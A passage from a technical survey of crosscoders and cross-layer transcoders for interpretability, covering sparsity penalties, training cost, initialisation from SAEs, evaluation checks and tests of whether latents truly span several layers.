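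The layers can still have unequal weight in the loss. If all the vectors at one layer share a large constant part, the decoder bias can supply it, but the part that varies between tokens, which the latents have to explain, would still count for little.

### How the penalty treats a feature spread over layers

In the original crosscoder loss, each latent's penalty is its activation times the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths. One could also treat the decoder vectors as a single long vector and use its length. For latent $i$ with decoder vectors $d_i^{\ell}$, the two versions are

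$$f_i \sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_i \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|^2}.$$

In a weakly causal crosscoder, both sums run only over the latent's own layer and later ones. The table gives the penalty for a latent with an activation of 1 that reads the first of four layers.

| Decoder lengths at the four layers | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
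| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 1.005 |

The sum penalizes the feature in the third row as much as four separate SAEs would, while the joint length gives a smaller penalty than the sum when a feature is spread over several layers. In the fourth row, a weak decoder vector at a second layer adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joint length. So the sum tends to remove weak decoder vectors, while the joint length mostly leaves them in place.

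Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. But they note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across the whole model, and may be preferable when layer-specific features don't matter. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report the same contrast for crosscoders that cover two models, where the sum encourages latents that belong to only one model and the joint length does not. They also point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but gives twice the benefit, because it reduces the error in both models. Even so, the choice of penalty partly determines how sharply latents seem to start and stop at particular layers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace a similar problem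 in model comparisons to this kind of training loss.

Some later work on CLTs uses the joint length. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which applies CLTs to image models, multiplies it by the latent's activation and a constant, then passes the result through the tanh function. Because tanh levels off at 1, each strongly active latent adds about 1 to the penalty, which is then close to the number of active latents.

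The penalty in Gemma Scope 2 counts active latents directly and does not depend on decoder lengths. McDougall and colleagues instead rescale the decoder columns to length 1 after every update, but they do not explain how this works for a latent with several decoder vectors. If the rule applies to the joint length of those vectors, a latent adds the same amount to the penalty whether it writes to one layer or four, and the penalty does not push weak decoder vectors to zero. A small decoder vector in these crosscoders would then be only weak evidence that the feature is present at that layer.

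### Keeping few latents active

With ReLU, the usual L1 penalty on total activation makes the active latents too weak. If a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 should represent content of strength $a$, training minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best activation is $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent's activation is 1.8 instead of 2.

JumpReLU avoids this because it leaves any activation above the latent's threshold $\theta_i$ unchanged. The loss can then penalise the number of active latents directly:

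$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0 .$$

A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) solve this by estimating how the loss, averaged over many inputs, would change with the threshold. The estimate uses only inputs that bring a latent very close to its threshold, within a window whose width is called the bandwidth (0.001 in Gemma Scope 2). For these inputs, it compares the extra reconstruction error from switching the latent off with the penalty $\lambda$ that this would remove. If the penalty is larger than the extra error, the threshold rises.

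BatchTopK needs no sparsity penalty. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a target average of 50 latents per token, it keeps the 204,800 largest activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. The average L0 is exactly 50, and difficult tokens can use more latents than easy ones. After training, researchers give each latent a fixed threshold, because in normal use there is no training batch to rank against. This makes the dictionary a JumpReLU dictionary.

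Zhuo and colleagues compared these methods on CLTs with 32,768 latents per layer and a budget of 360 active latents per token across all 36 layers. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. They also tested a version of TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each token. The budget was either split equally between layers or shared across all of them.

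| Method | Active latents per token | FVU | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| BatchTopK, with fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | not given |
| TopK, equal budget per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK, budget shared by all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

BatchTopK lost its advantage when fixed thresholds replaced the ranking. Zhuo and colleagues set each threshold by averaging over the batches in which the latent fired. Latents tend to fire in bursts, so these batches had unusually strong activations and the thresholds came out too high, especially for rare latents.

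The poor result for JumpReLU is surprising, because *Jumping Ahead* found that JumpReLU SAEs matched or beat TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Zhuo and colleagues compared the methods on a single model, the result favours the method they were proposing, and they report that JumpReLU needed careful tuning. Still, the gap is large enough that we can't assume a result for SAEs carries over to dictionaries that cover many layers.

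With a shared budget, training also determines how many latents each layer gets. When the budget was split equally, the FVU was above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 but under 4 percent in the last layer. With the shared budget, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents per token, and the last layer received 0.9. Early layers got more latents than their low FVU would suggest, probably because early latents can help reconstruct every later layer.

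Gemma Scope 2 does not make entirely clear how its crosscoders were trained. The main text describes JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. According to an appendix, the release contains only JumpReLU dictionaries, but the team typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. Both accounts can be true of the released weights, but anyone who wants to reproduce the crosscoders has to guess which training method was used for them.

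### Holding L0 at a target

With an ordinary L0 penalty, the final L0 is hard to predict from $\lambda$, so reaching a chosen value takes several training runs. McDougall and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a quadratic one around a target $L_0^{\star}$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\star}}\,\big(\|f\|_0 - L_0^{\star}\big)^2 .$$

They say that the factor $2/L_0^{\star}$ makes the gradient roughly match that of the ordinary penalty $\lambda\|f\|_0$ when L0 is twice the target, but the formula gives a gradient four times as large. The gradient with respect to L0 is $4\lambda(L_0 - L_0^{\star})/L_0^{\star}$, which equals $4\lambda$ at twice the target, while the ordinary penalty has a gradient of $\lambda$. A factor of $1/(2L_0^{\star})$ would make the two match.

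*Jumping Ahead* used an earlier version, $\lambda(\|f\|_0/L_0^{\star} - 1)^2$. The next table compares all four for a target of 50 and a current L0 of 100.

| Penalty | Size | Gradient per extra latent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L0 penalty | $100\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| Quadratic, *Jumping Ahead* | $\lambda$ | $0.04\lambda$ |
| Quadratic, Gemma Scope 2 as printed | $100\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |
| Quadratic with factor $1/(2L_0^{\star})$ | $25\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

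With the printed factor, the quadratic penalty is the same size as the ordinary one at this point, which may be where the factor came from. The discrepancy doesn't matter to someone who tunes $\lambda$ from scratch, because scaling $\lambda$ has the same effect as scaling the factor. But a $\lambda$ copied from a run that used the other factor would make the penalty four times too strong or too weak.

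Zhuo and colleagues used the printed version with $\lambda = 5$ and a target of 360, and L0 stalled at 452. Some overshoot is built into any quadratic penalty, because its gradient shrinks to zero at the target while extra latents still reduce the reconstruction error. If one more active latent reduces the error by $m$, training settles where the two effects balance:

$$\frac{4\lambda(L_0 - L_0^{\star})}{L_0^{\star}} = m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_0 = L_0^{\star}\Big(1 + \frac{m}{4\lambda}\Big).$$

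In their run, the gradient at an L0 of 452 was 4 × 5 × 92 / 360, or about 5.1. A larger $\lambda$ would bring L0 closer to the target, but they found that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly. Both groups raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero, McDougall and colleagues over the first 50,000 steps.

Choosing the target L0 is a separate problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads SAEs to learn incorrect features, and there is no obvious reason why crosscoders would be different. A target of 50 also means something different in a weakly causal crosscoder than in an SAE. If the active latents were spread evenly over the four layers, only 12.5 of them could help reconstruct the first layer, while all 50 could help reconstruct the last. The crosscoder would therefore probably reconstruct the first layer less well than an SAE with an L0 of 50, unless training shifts many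 of the active latents to that layer.

### Latents that fire too often

Controlling L0 does not prevent some latents from firing on a large share of all tokens. The average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so two latents that each fire on half of all tokens add as much to it as 100 latents that each fire on 1 percent. Very frequent latents often seem uninterpretable.

Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. If $p_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$, one can write the penalty as

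$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\Big(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\Big),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the quadratic term starts to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the two frequent latents now cost $6\lambda$ and the 100 rare ones cost $1.1\lambda$. On SAEs with 131,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0. When they weighted each latent by its frequency, automated interpretability scores tended to improve. Gemma Scope 2 combines a frequency penalty of this kind with the quadratic L0 penalty.

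A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that some frequent latents may be real, since a model could use a few directions on nearly every token, for instance to represent a quantity that always has some value. A penalty on frequency would then split these directions into rarer latents that look more interpretable but describe the model less well. This is a good objection, and interpretability scores can't settle it because they would improve whether or not the frequent latents were real. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith themselves were unsure whether the change was an improvement overall.

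### Containing the cost

A crosscoder with 1 million latents spread evenly over four layers of width 4,000 has 14 billion weights, by the formula in the previous section. With an L0 of 50, only one latent in 20,000 is active on a given token, so if the decoder uses ordinary matrix multiplication, nearly all of its multiplications are by zero.

According to McDougall and colleagues, sparse kernels, which skip inactive latents, make computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The encoder still has to compute every latent to find out which are active. In a four-layer causal crosscoder, each latent has one encoder vector and, on average, 2.5 decoder vectors, so sparse decoding can remove at most about 71 percent of the multiplications in a forward pass.

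Sparse kernels don't reduce the memory that the weights take up, so McDougall and colleagues split the latents over many devices. Each device computes its own latents and their contribution to the reconstruction, and the devices then add up the results. In the BatchTopK version, each device also selects its own most active latents, so a latent on one device can be set to zero while a weaker one on another device stays active.

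Zhuo and colleagues instead divide the encoder by latents and the decoder by output dimensions, so the devices only need to exchange the few active latents. On 128 GPUs, their method reduced the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speed-up. About 70 percent of the saving came from the new division of work, and the rest from skipping inactive latents.

Smaller crosscoders don't need any of this. The experiments in *fmxcoders* used acausal dictionaries with 16,384 latents on eight layers. A run on one H100 GPU took from 12 hours for GPT-2 small to 42 hours for Gemma 2 2B.

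### Starting from single-layer SAEs

McDougall and colleagues save more time by starting each crosscoder from SAEs they had already trained. Single-layer SAEs train faster than crosscoders and are easier to run in parallel. These SAEs use a method called Matryoshka training, which requires the first latents in the list to give a good reconstruction on their own. The most important latents therefore tend to come first, so one can shorten an SAE by keeping only the start of its list.

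Their first attempt joined the starts of the four lists, but this produced many duplicates, since the same feature often has a latent at several layers. The improved procedure goes through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest:

1. Choose latents from the start of the first SAE's list.
2. For each chosen latent, find the most similar latent in each later SAE and strike it out. The measure of similarity is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, which shows how strongly the earlier direction would activate the later latent.
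3. Go to the next SAE and choose from the latents that remain.

Suppose the first SAE's list starts with latents for French and legal text, and the second SAE's list starts with latents for French, legal text, tax tables and Latin. The procedure takes the French and legal text latents from the first list, removes their counterparts from the second list, and then takes the tax table and Latin latents from the second list.

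As described, the procedure has some weaknesses. It sets no minimum similarity, so a latent with no real counterpart at a later layer will still cause some unrelated latent to be struck out. It can also miss duplicates whose direction has changed between layers, and Lindsey and colleagues found that such changes are common. It always assigns a shared feature to the earliest SAE that has a latent for it, so a latent's layer of origin depends partly on how the crosscoder was initialized. The technical paper does not give the starting values of a latent's decoder vectors for later layers, which no single-layer SAE can supply directly. One could use the decoder vectors of the latents that the procedure struck out, or repeat the vector from the latent's own layer.

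The combined dictionary starts with too many active latents because each SAE adds its own L0. McDougall and colleagues therefore start with a high target L0, based on the sum of the chosen latents' L0 values, and lower it to 50 or 150 over 50,000 steps. With batches of 4,096 tokens, this takes about 205 million tokens. They use the same approach for CLTs.

### Why the decoders stay close to their starting values

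While training one crosscoder, McDougall and colleagues tracked the average cosine similarity between the decoder vectors and their starting values. The similarity fell but remained fairly high, so they conclude that latents from single-layer SAEs are good approximations of what the multi-layer model needs to learn.

The same result could mean that joint training adds little. A crosscoder is supposed to find features that single-layer SAEs miss, such as those that several layers build together. If nearly all its latents remain close to SAE latents, it may mainly remove duplicates, which is useful but a smaller achievement. Alternatively, better solutions may exist far from the starting point, but training may not reach them with a small learning rate ($7 \times 10^{-5}$ here). Some latents may also have changed more than the average similarity suggests. At a similarity of 0.8, 36 percent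 of a vector's squared length lies outside its original direction, and a minority of latents could change completely without affecting the average much.

McDougall and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would help to decide between these readings. The first would compare their crosscoder with one trained from random weights using the same amount of compute. If the two reach a similar loss but learn different latents, the starting point determines much of what a crosscoder finds. The second would compare their crosscoder with the combined dictionary as it was before joint training, with only its thresholds and the decoder vectors for later layers adjusted. If the fully trained crosscoder is hardly better, joint training contributes little.

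### The first checks on a trained crosscoder

A low total loss can hide a failure at one layer, so the first thing to check is each layer's FVU. A layer that does much worse than the others may have had too little weight in the loss or too few latents. Comparing the result with an SAE at the same layer also helps. *fmxcoders* found that standard acausal crosscoders reconstructed activations worse than SAEs on all four models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, they explained 78 percent of the variance, compared with 87 percent for the SAEs. This may be partly because the crosscoder had only 64 active latents for eight layers together, while each SAE probably had 64 for its own layer.

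What counts as a good FVU depends on the dictionary. The crosscoders that Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained for two kinds of small language model left about 13 percent of the variance unexplained. The best CLT of Zhuo and colleagues left 27 percent, but it had the harder task of predicting MLP outputs. The FVU can also be misleading. On Pythia-410M, the crosscoder in *fmxcoders* explained 98.6 percent of the variance, yet the average cosine similarity between its reconstructions and the true activations was only 0.87. This could happen if a few very long activation vectors dominated the variance.

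The next check is to replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much its next-token prediction loss rises. This shows whether the part missing from the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. For a crosscoder, it's best to replace one layer at a time, since a change at an early layer also changes the input to later latents. McDougall and colleagues found that their SAEs had similar FVU values at all sites, but the rise in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream, where the crosscoders operate, than for MLP or attention outputs.

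Dead latents never or almost never fire, so they waste capacity. *Jumping Ahead* counts a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, while Zhuo and colleagues use a window of about 8 million tokens. The usual remedy with TopK and BatchTopK is an extra loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others, which gives them a gradient again. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses such a term for its BatchTopK crosscoders. With JumpReLU, a common alternative is a small penalty that pushes up the inputs of dead latents until they cross their thresholds.

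A short run is also worth repeating with different starting lengths for the decoder vectors. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* cites a warning from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that training cross-layer crosscoders is quite sensitive to this setting. The replication used a length of 0.08 without tuning it systematically. Starting from trained SAEs, as Gemma Scope 2 does, largely avoids having to choose a length.

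The last column of the table shows which dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have published results for each check.

| Check | Sign of failure | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | much higher than in comparable SAEs | SAEs, transcoders and CLTs |
| Rise in the model's loss | large even though FVU is low | SAEs |
| Dead latents | a large share of the dictionary | none |
| Over-frequent latents | many fire on more than 10 percent of tokens | SAEs |
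| Balance between layers | one layer has a far higher or lower FVU than the rest | none |
| Starting length of decoder vectors | small changes alter the loss or the number of dead latents | none |
| Similarity to starting values | no clear threshold | crosscoders |

McDougall and colleagues also scored the interpretability of latents only for SAEs, and compared attribution graphs only for transcoders and CLTs. Anyone who uses the released crosscoders should therefore run the checks on the model, width and L0 they plan to study. Each dictionary's configuration file gives its exact L0.

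## Checking whether a feature really spans several layers

A crosscoder can reconstruct its layers well even if few of its latents span several layers. Researchers usually look for latents that do by examining their decoder vectors. The length of a latent's decoder vector at a layer indicates how much the latent contributes there, and the cosine similarity between its vectors at two layers indicates whether its direction has changed. Both measurements can be computed from the weights alone, but they describe only the latent's output and don't show what activates it.

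### Decoder lengths and directions

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the length of the decoder vector at each layer for 50 randomly chosen latents from their 18-layer acausal crosscoder, after scaling each latent's longest vector to 1. For most latents, the length peaked at one layer and fell off before and after it, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many latents had decoder vectors of considerable length at most or all layers.

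Some of a feature's fading at later layers may only reflect the scale of the activations. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training, and Lawson and colleagues found that residual stream vectors in Pythia models grow longer with depth. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 5 at every layer from 6 to 12, while the average length of the stream doubles from 50 to 100. After normalisation, the feature's decoder length falls from 0.1 to 0.05, even though its contribution has not changed. Multiplying each decoder length by its layer's scale recovers the raw length. The normalised lengths show how prominent a feature is at each layer, and the raw lengths show whether the model has added to it or removed some of it.

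The latents differed a good deal in how stable their directions were across layers. One latent's direction changed about as quickly as its length faded, another's stayed fairly stable, and a third's changed rapidly even though the latent was present throughout the model. Most directions were much more stable than chance, but they drifted substantially even between layers where the vectors remained long. A direction can be much more stable than chance and still change a lot, because two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.2 is far above that, yet it leaves 96 percent of the second vector's squared length outside the first direction.

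Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections do not simply relay these features, since a relayed vector would keep its direction. But the decoder vectors could show the same drift in direction if the latent had merged two features that are active on the same inputs, such as "Paris" and "the capital of France".

Gradual growth is just as ambiguous, since either amplification or cross-layer superposition can produce it. Lindsey and colleagues say circuit analysis would ideally settle such cases. For example, if layers 5 and 6 both contribute to a feature, one could remove layer 5's contribution and run layer 6 again. Layer 6's contribution would disappear if it depended on amplifying what layer 5 wrote. It would remain if the two layers worked in parallel, as in cross-layer superposition, because layer 6 would be reading the same earlier content as layer 5.

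### Which layers a latent depends on

*fmxcoders* compares what the latents of acausal crosscoders write with what they depend on. Its first measure, norm coherence, uses the decoder lengths. For latent $i$ and $L$ layers, it is

$$c_i^{norm} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|}{\max_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|}.$$

The value is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and $L$ if all its decoder vectors are equally long. The other measure, functional coherence, uses the latent's activation $f_i$. One sets the input from layer $\ell$ to zero, leaves the other layers as they are, and records the relative change in activation:

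$$S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{func} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If an activation of 2 falls to 0.2 when one layer is missing, the latent's dependence on that layer is 0.9.

The two measures can disagree sharply. For example, a latent on eight layers might have one decoder vector of length 1.0 and seven of length 0.9. Its norm coherence is (1.0 + 6.3) / 1.0 = 7.3, so it appears to span all eight layers almost evenly. But if its dependence is 0.9 on one layer, 0.1 on another and 0.05 on each of the other six, its functional coherence is only (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 1.4, so its activation comes mostly from one layer.

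*fmxcoders* reports that this is the typical case. The experiments used eight consecutive layers from the middle of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-410M, the only model with published distributions, the average norm coherence was above 7 and the average functional coherence was about 2. The paper describes a functional coherence of about 2 as dependence on about two layers, but a latent with a dependence of 0.7 on one layer and 0.1 on each of the other seven also scores 2.

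The formula for functional coherence also fails when a latent is inactive on the full input but becomes active when a layer is missing. The denominator is then only $\epsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$ in these experiments, so a few such inputs would swamp the average. The measure therefore makes sense only if the average is limited to inputs where the latent is active on the full input, a restriction that *fmxcoders* doesn't mention.

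A latent can have a low functional coherence score even when its feature spans many layers. If a feature persists in the residual stream from layer 8 to layer 15, an encoder can detect it from just one of those layers, so the latent's score would be near 1 even though the feature is present at all eight. A low score is better evidence about features that several layers build jointly, because detecting such a feature should require input from each of those layers. The result therefore suggests that acausal crosscoders find few jointly built features, but it is weak evidence about how many persistent ones they find.

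### Sharing weights and hiding layers

*fmxcoders* attributes the low scores to two properties of the standard design. A latent's weights at different layers are not tied to each other, and the loss does not discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. The paper proposes a change to address each property.

To tie the weights together, it uses a low-rank factorisation. The encoder weight for dimension $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ is no longer a free number. It is computed from three small matrices:

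$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\,(A_j\, B_i\, C_{\ell}).$$

Each dimension $j$ has a matrix $A_j$, each latent $i$ has a matrix $B_i$, and each layer $\ell$ has a matrix $C_{\ell}$. The trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form with its own matrices. For Gemma 2 2B, the eight layer matrices contain 3,072 numbers in total, and all 16,384 latents share them. The encoder still has about 300 million weights, as many as a standard one, so the factorisation constrains the weights without making the crosscoder smaller.

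To discourage latents from relying on a single layer, training randomly sets some layers' inputs to zero. Each layer's input has a 5 percent chance of being zeroed for each token, so about a third of tokens have at least one of the eight layers missing. The crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight. A latent that reads only a missing layer does not activate, which worsens the reconstruction at every layer it should have written to.

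For each of six classification datasets, the researchers then chose the single latent that best separated the classes in the training data and measured its F1 score on new data. The tasks included identifying languages, news topics and the sentiment of product reviews. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, judge from each latent's strongest examples whether it represented a concept with a shared meaning or a surface pattern such as digits or punctuation. The last two columns count the latents it judged semantic.

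| Model | F1, SAE | F1, standard crosscoder | F1, factorised | F1, factorised and masked | Semantic latents, standard | Semantic latents, factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

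The factorised crosscoder also reconstructed better, with a squared error 25 to 50 percent lower than the standard crosscoder's. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 86 percent of the variance, almost as much as the SAEs. It had no more active latents than the standard crosscoder, so having few active latents is not the main reason the standard crosscoder did worse.

Limited capacity can't be the reason either. Multiplying out the three matrices turns any factorised crosscoder into an equivalent standard one, so the standard crosscoder could have represented the better solution, but training didn't reach it. All versions used the same learning rate and schedule, so a better-tuned standard crosscoder might close part of the gap. The main results also come from only one training run per version.

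Different versions of the crosscoder did best on probing and on functional coherence. Factorisation alone has the best F1 score on all four models, but its functional coherence is still about 2. Masking alone doesn't raise functional coherence either. Combining the two roughly doubles it, but scores 5 to 9 points lower on probing than factorisation alone. In a further sweep on Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose steadily as the chance of masking increased from 0 to 10 percent, while F1 fell by up to 14 points. So the latents that best identified a language or a topic were not the ones that drew on the most layers, and a good probing score is not evidence that a crosscoder has found cross-layer features.

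The rise in functional coherence is also partly a result of the training method, because masking trains latents to stay active when a layer's input is zero, and functional coherence measures how well they do so. The semantic counts are more independent of masking. In the masked version for Gemma 2 2B, latents for US states and cities, verbs of advocacy and supernatural beings had a functional coherence of about 7, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. Their norm coherence hardly differed. A low score is not a fault in a latent for something as simple as a digit, because a model can detect a digit with one layer.

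*fmxcoders* gives no semantic counts for the version without masking, so it is unclear whether masking or factorisation produced the additional concepts. According to the paper, small judges do not always reliably separate meaning from grammatical role. All the crosscoders covered only eight middle layers, and features may persist or change differently near a model's input and output.

### When a latent reads only one layer

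Functional coherence isn't useful for evaluating a causal crosscoder, because each latent reads from only one layer and the score is therefore always 1. Decoder vectors still vary in length, but a long one can be interpreted in two ways. If a latent at layer 16 has a long decoder vector at layer 40, the vector may describe content that the model carries forward from layer 16, or content that merely tends to be present at layer 40 whenever the latent is active.

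These later decoder vectors make up much of what such dictionaries learn. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how much of each latent's squared decoder length lay in layers after the one it read, using two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The share was above 80 percent for most latents that did not closely match a single neuron, and about 50 percent for a group of late-layer latents that did. High shares partly reflect the number of later layers, since a latent at the first of 16 layers would have a share of 94 percent if all its decoder vectors were equally long.

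Training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of content, because it rewards any accurate prediction. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map with a constant term, fitted from one layer's activations to a later layer's, explained much of the variance at the later layer in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. They describe the predictable part as information that the stream carries forward or lightly transforms. However, the fit would be equally good if later layers computed something new that always accompanied the earlier content. In Gemma 2 9B, the fit worsened with the distance between layers, so the problem may be most serious for crosscoders whose layers are far apart, such as those in Gemma Scope 2.

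A latent's later decoder vectors can be misleading even when they predict accurately, because they may describe something the network has not yet computed at the latent's layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a hand-built network that works out a logical formula in two steps, with the second MLP combining the results of the first. A CLT trained on this network reproduced it perfectly without ever activating a latent at the second layer. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly through their later decoder vectors. In the network itself, cutting the connection between the two MLPs destroys the answer, so the first MLP does not compute it alone.

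### An ablation at the layer of origin

An intervention could show which kind of content a later decoder vector describes. The following is a proposal for weakly causal crosscoders, not an account of results. Take a latent $i$ that reads layer $s$ and has activation $f_i$ on some token. The crosscoder attributes the vector $p^{\ell} = f_i\, d_i^{\,s\to\ell}$ at a later layer $\ell$ to this latent. One removes the latent's contribution at its own layer, lets the model run on, and measures how much the later layer changes:

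$$\tilde{a}^{s} = a^{s} - f_i\, d_i^{\,s\to s}, \qquad \Delta^{\ell} = a^{\ell} - \tilde{a}^{\ell}.$$

If the later content depends on what the latent represents at layer $s$, the change $\Delta^{\ell}$ should resemble $p^{\ell}$. If the two are only correlated, the later layer will still contain that content after the removal.

The residual stream is a sum, so one can split the change further:

$$\Delta^{\ell} = f_i\, d_i^{\,s\to s} + R^{\ell}.$$

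The first term is the removed vector, which would have reached layer $\ell$ unchanged if no layer had responded to it. $R^{\ell}$ is the response of the layers in between, which may delete some of the original vector or compute something new from it. In a two-dimensional example, let $f_i = 2$, $d_i^{\,s\to s} = (1, 0)$ and $d_i^{\,s\to\ell} = (0.5, 1)$, and suppose the measured change is $(1, 0.4)$.

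| Part | Vector at the later layer |
|---|---|
| What the crosscoder attributes to the latent, $p^{\ell}$ | (1, 2) |
| Original vector, if no layer responds to it | (2, 0) |
| Response of the layers in between, $R^{\ell}$ | (−1, 0.4) |
| Measured effect, $\Delta^{\ell}$ | (1, 0.4) |
| Remainder, $p^{\ell} - \Delta^{\ell}$ | (0, 1.6) |

Here the intermediate layers deleted half of the original vector and used it to compute a little new content. Most of what the crosscoder attributes to the latent in the second dimension does not depend on the latent. As a single score, one could use the share of the attributed vector that the ablation accounts for:

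$$\frac{\Delta^{\ell} \cdot p^{\ell}}{\|p^{\ell}\|^2} = \frac{1 + 0.8}{5} = 0.36.$$

This also shows whether a feature persists across layers or the layers in between compute something new from it, which a high score alone would not show. If a model looks up "the capital of France" from "Paris", removing the latent for "Paris" also removes the looked-up fact. The later decoder vector then passes the test, but the effect appears in $R^{\ell}$, which shows that the layers in between computed the fact.

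A low score is harder to interpret. Another latent, or the part of the stream that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, may contain the same content at layer $s$, so that content would still reach later layers after the vector is removed. One could check this by removing similar latents together, or by adding the latent's vector on text where it is absent and seeing whether the predicted content appears later. The comparison should average over many tokens, because the effect varies between tokens while a decoder vector is fixed. Removing another active latent's vector of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

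A low score could be a good sign for a CLT, because its latents are meant to capture features that several MLPs compute in parallel from the same earlier content. If the MLPs do work in parallel, removing only a latent's contribution to the first MLP's output should leave the others still making their own contributions. A large change would instead suggest a chain of steps, as in the toy network.

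### One SAE for every layer

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues is one way to link layers without a crosscoder. It treats each layer's activation vector as a separate training example, so a latent has its own activation at every layer. This shows at which layers the latent is active on a given token. A crosscoder can't show this because each of its latents has a single activation for all layers.

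Lawson and colleagues started with a joint code like a crosscoder's and abandoned it, partly for this reason. They also objected that such a code requires running the whole model first, and that it combines content from early and late layers at a token position even though attention may have changed that content greatly in between. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids the need to run the whole model first, because each latent needs input only from its own layer. But it still assumes that one activation fixes the latent's strength at every later layer.

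Their finding that a latent is often active at only one layer for a given token suggests that this assumption often fails. Averaging over many tokens hides this pattern. Across 10 million tokens, the variance of the layers at which a typical latent was active was 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all latents together. A crosscoder's decoder lengths also summarise many tokens, so lengths that are similar across layers could hide the same pattern.

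### Matching separate SAEs

One can also train an SAE at each layer and match their latents afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for Gemma 2 2B using only the SAEs' weights. They paired each latent at one layer with exactly one latent at the next, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the paired weights. Before pairing, they multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's activation threshold. The thresholds grow with the length of the stream's vectors, so this puts the decoder vectors of different layers on their actual scales.

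When a language model compared the written descriptions of matched latents, their similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers but remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that the early SAEs caused this, because their L0 varied widely from layer to layer. Matching improved when they chose SAEs with similar L0 values, so the poor matches before layer 10 are weak evidence that early features change quickly.

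They also tested the matches inside the model. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, passed the activations to the matched latents of the next layer, and used that layer's decoder in place of the real computation. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's loss only slightly, but keeping the earlier layer's reconstruction and skipping the next layer did about as well. The result shows that adjacent layers are similar, but not that the individual matches are right.

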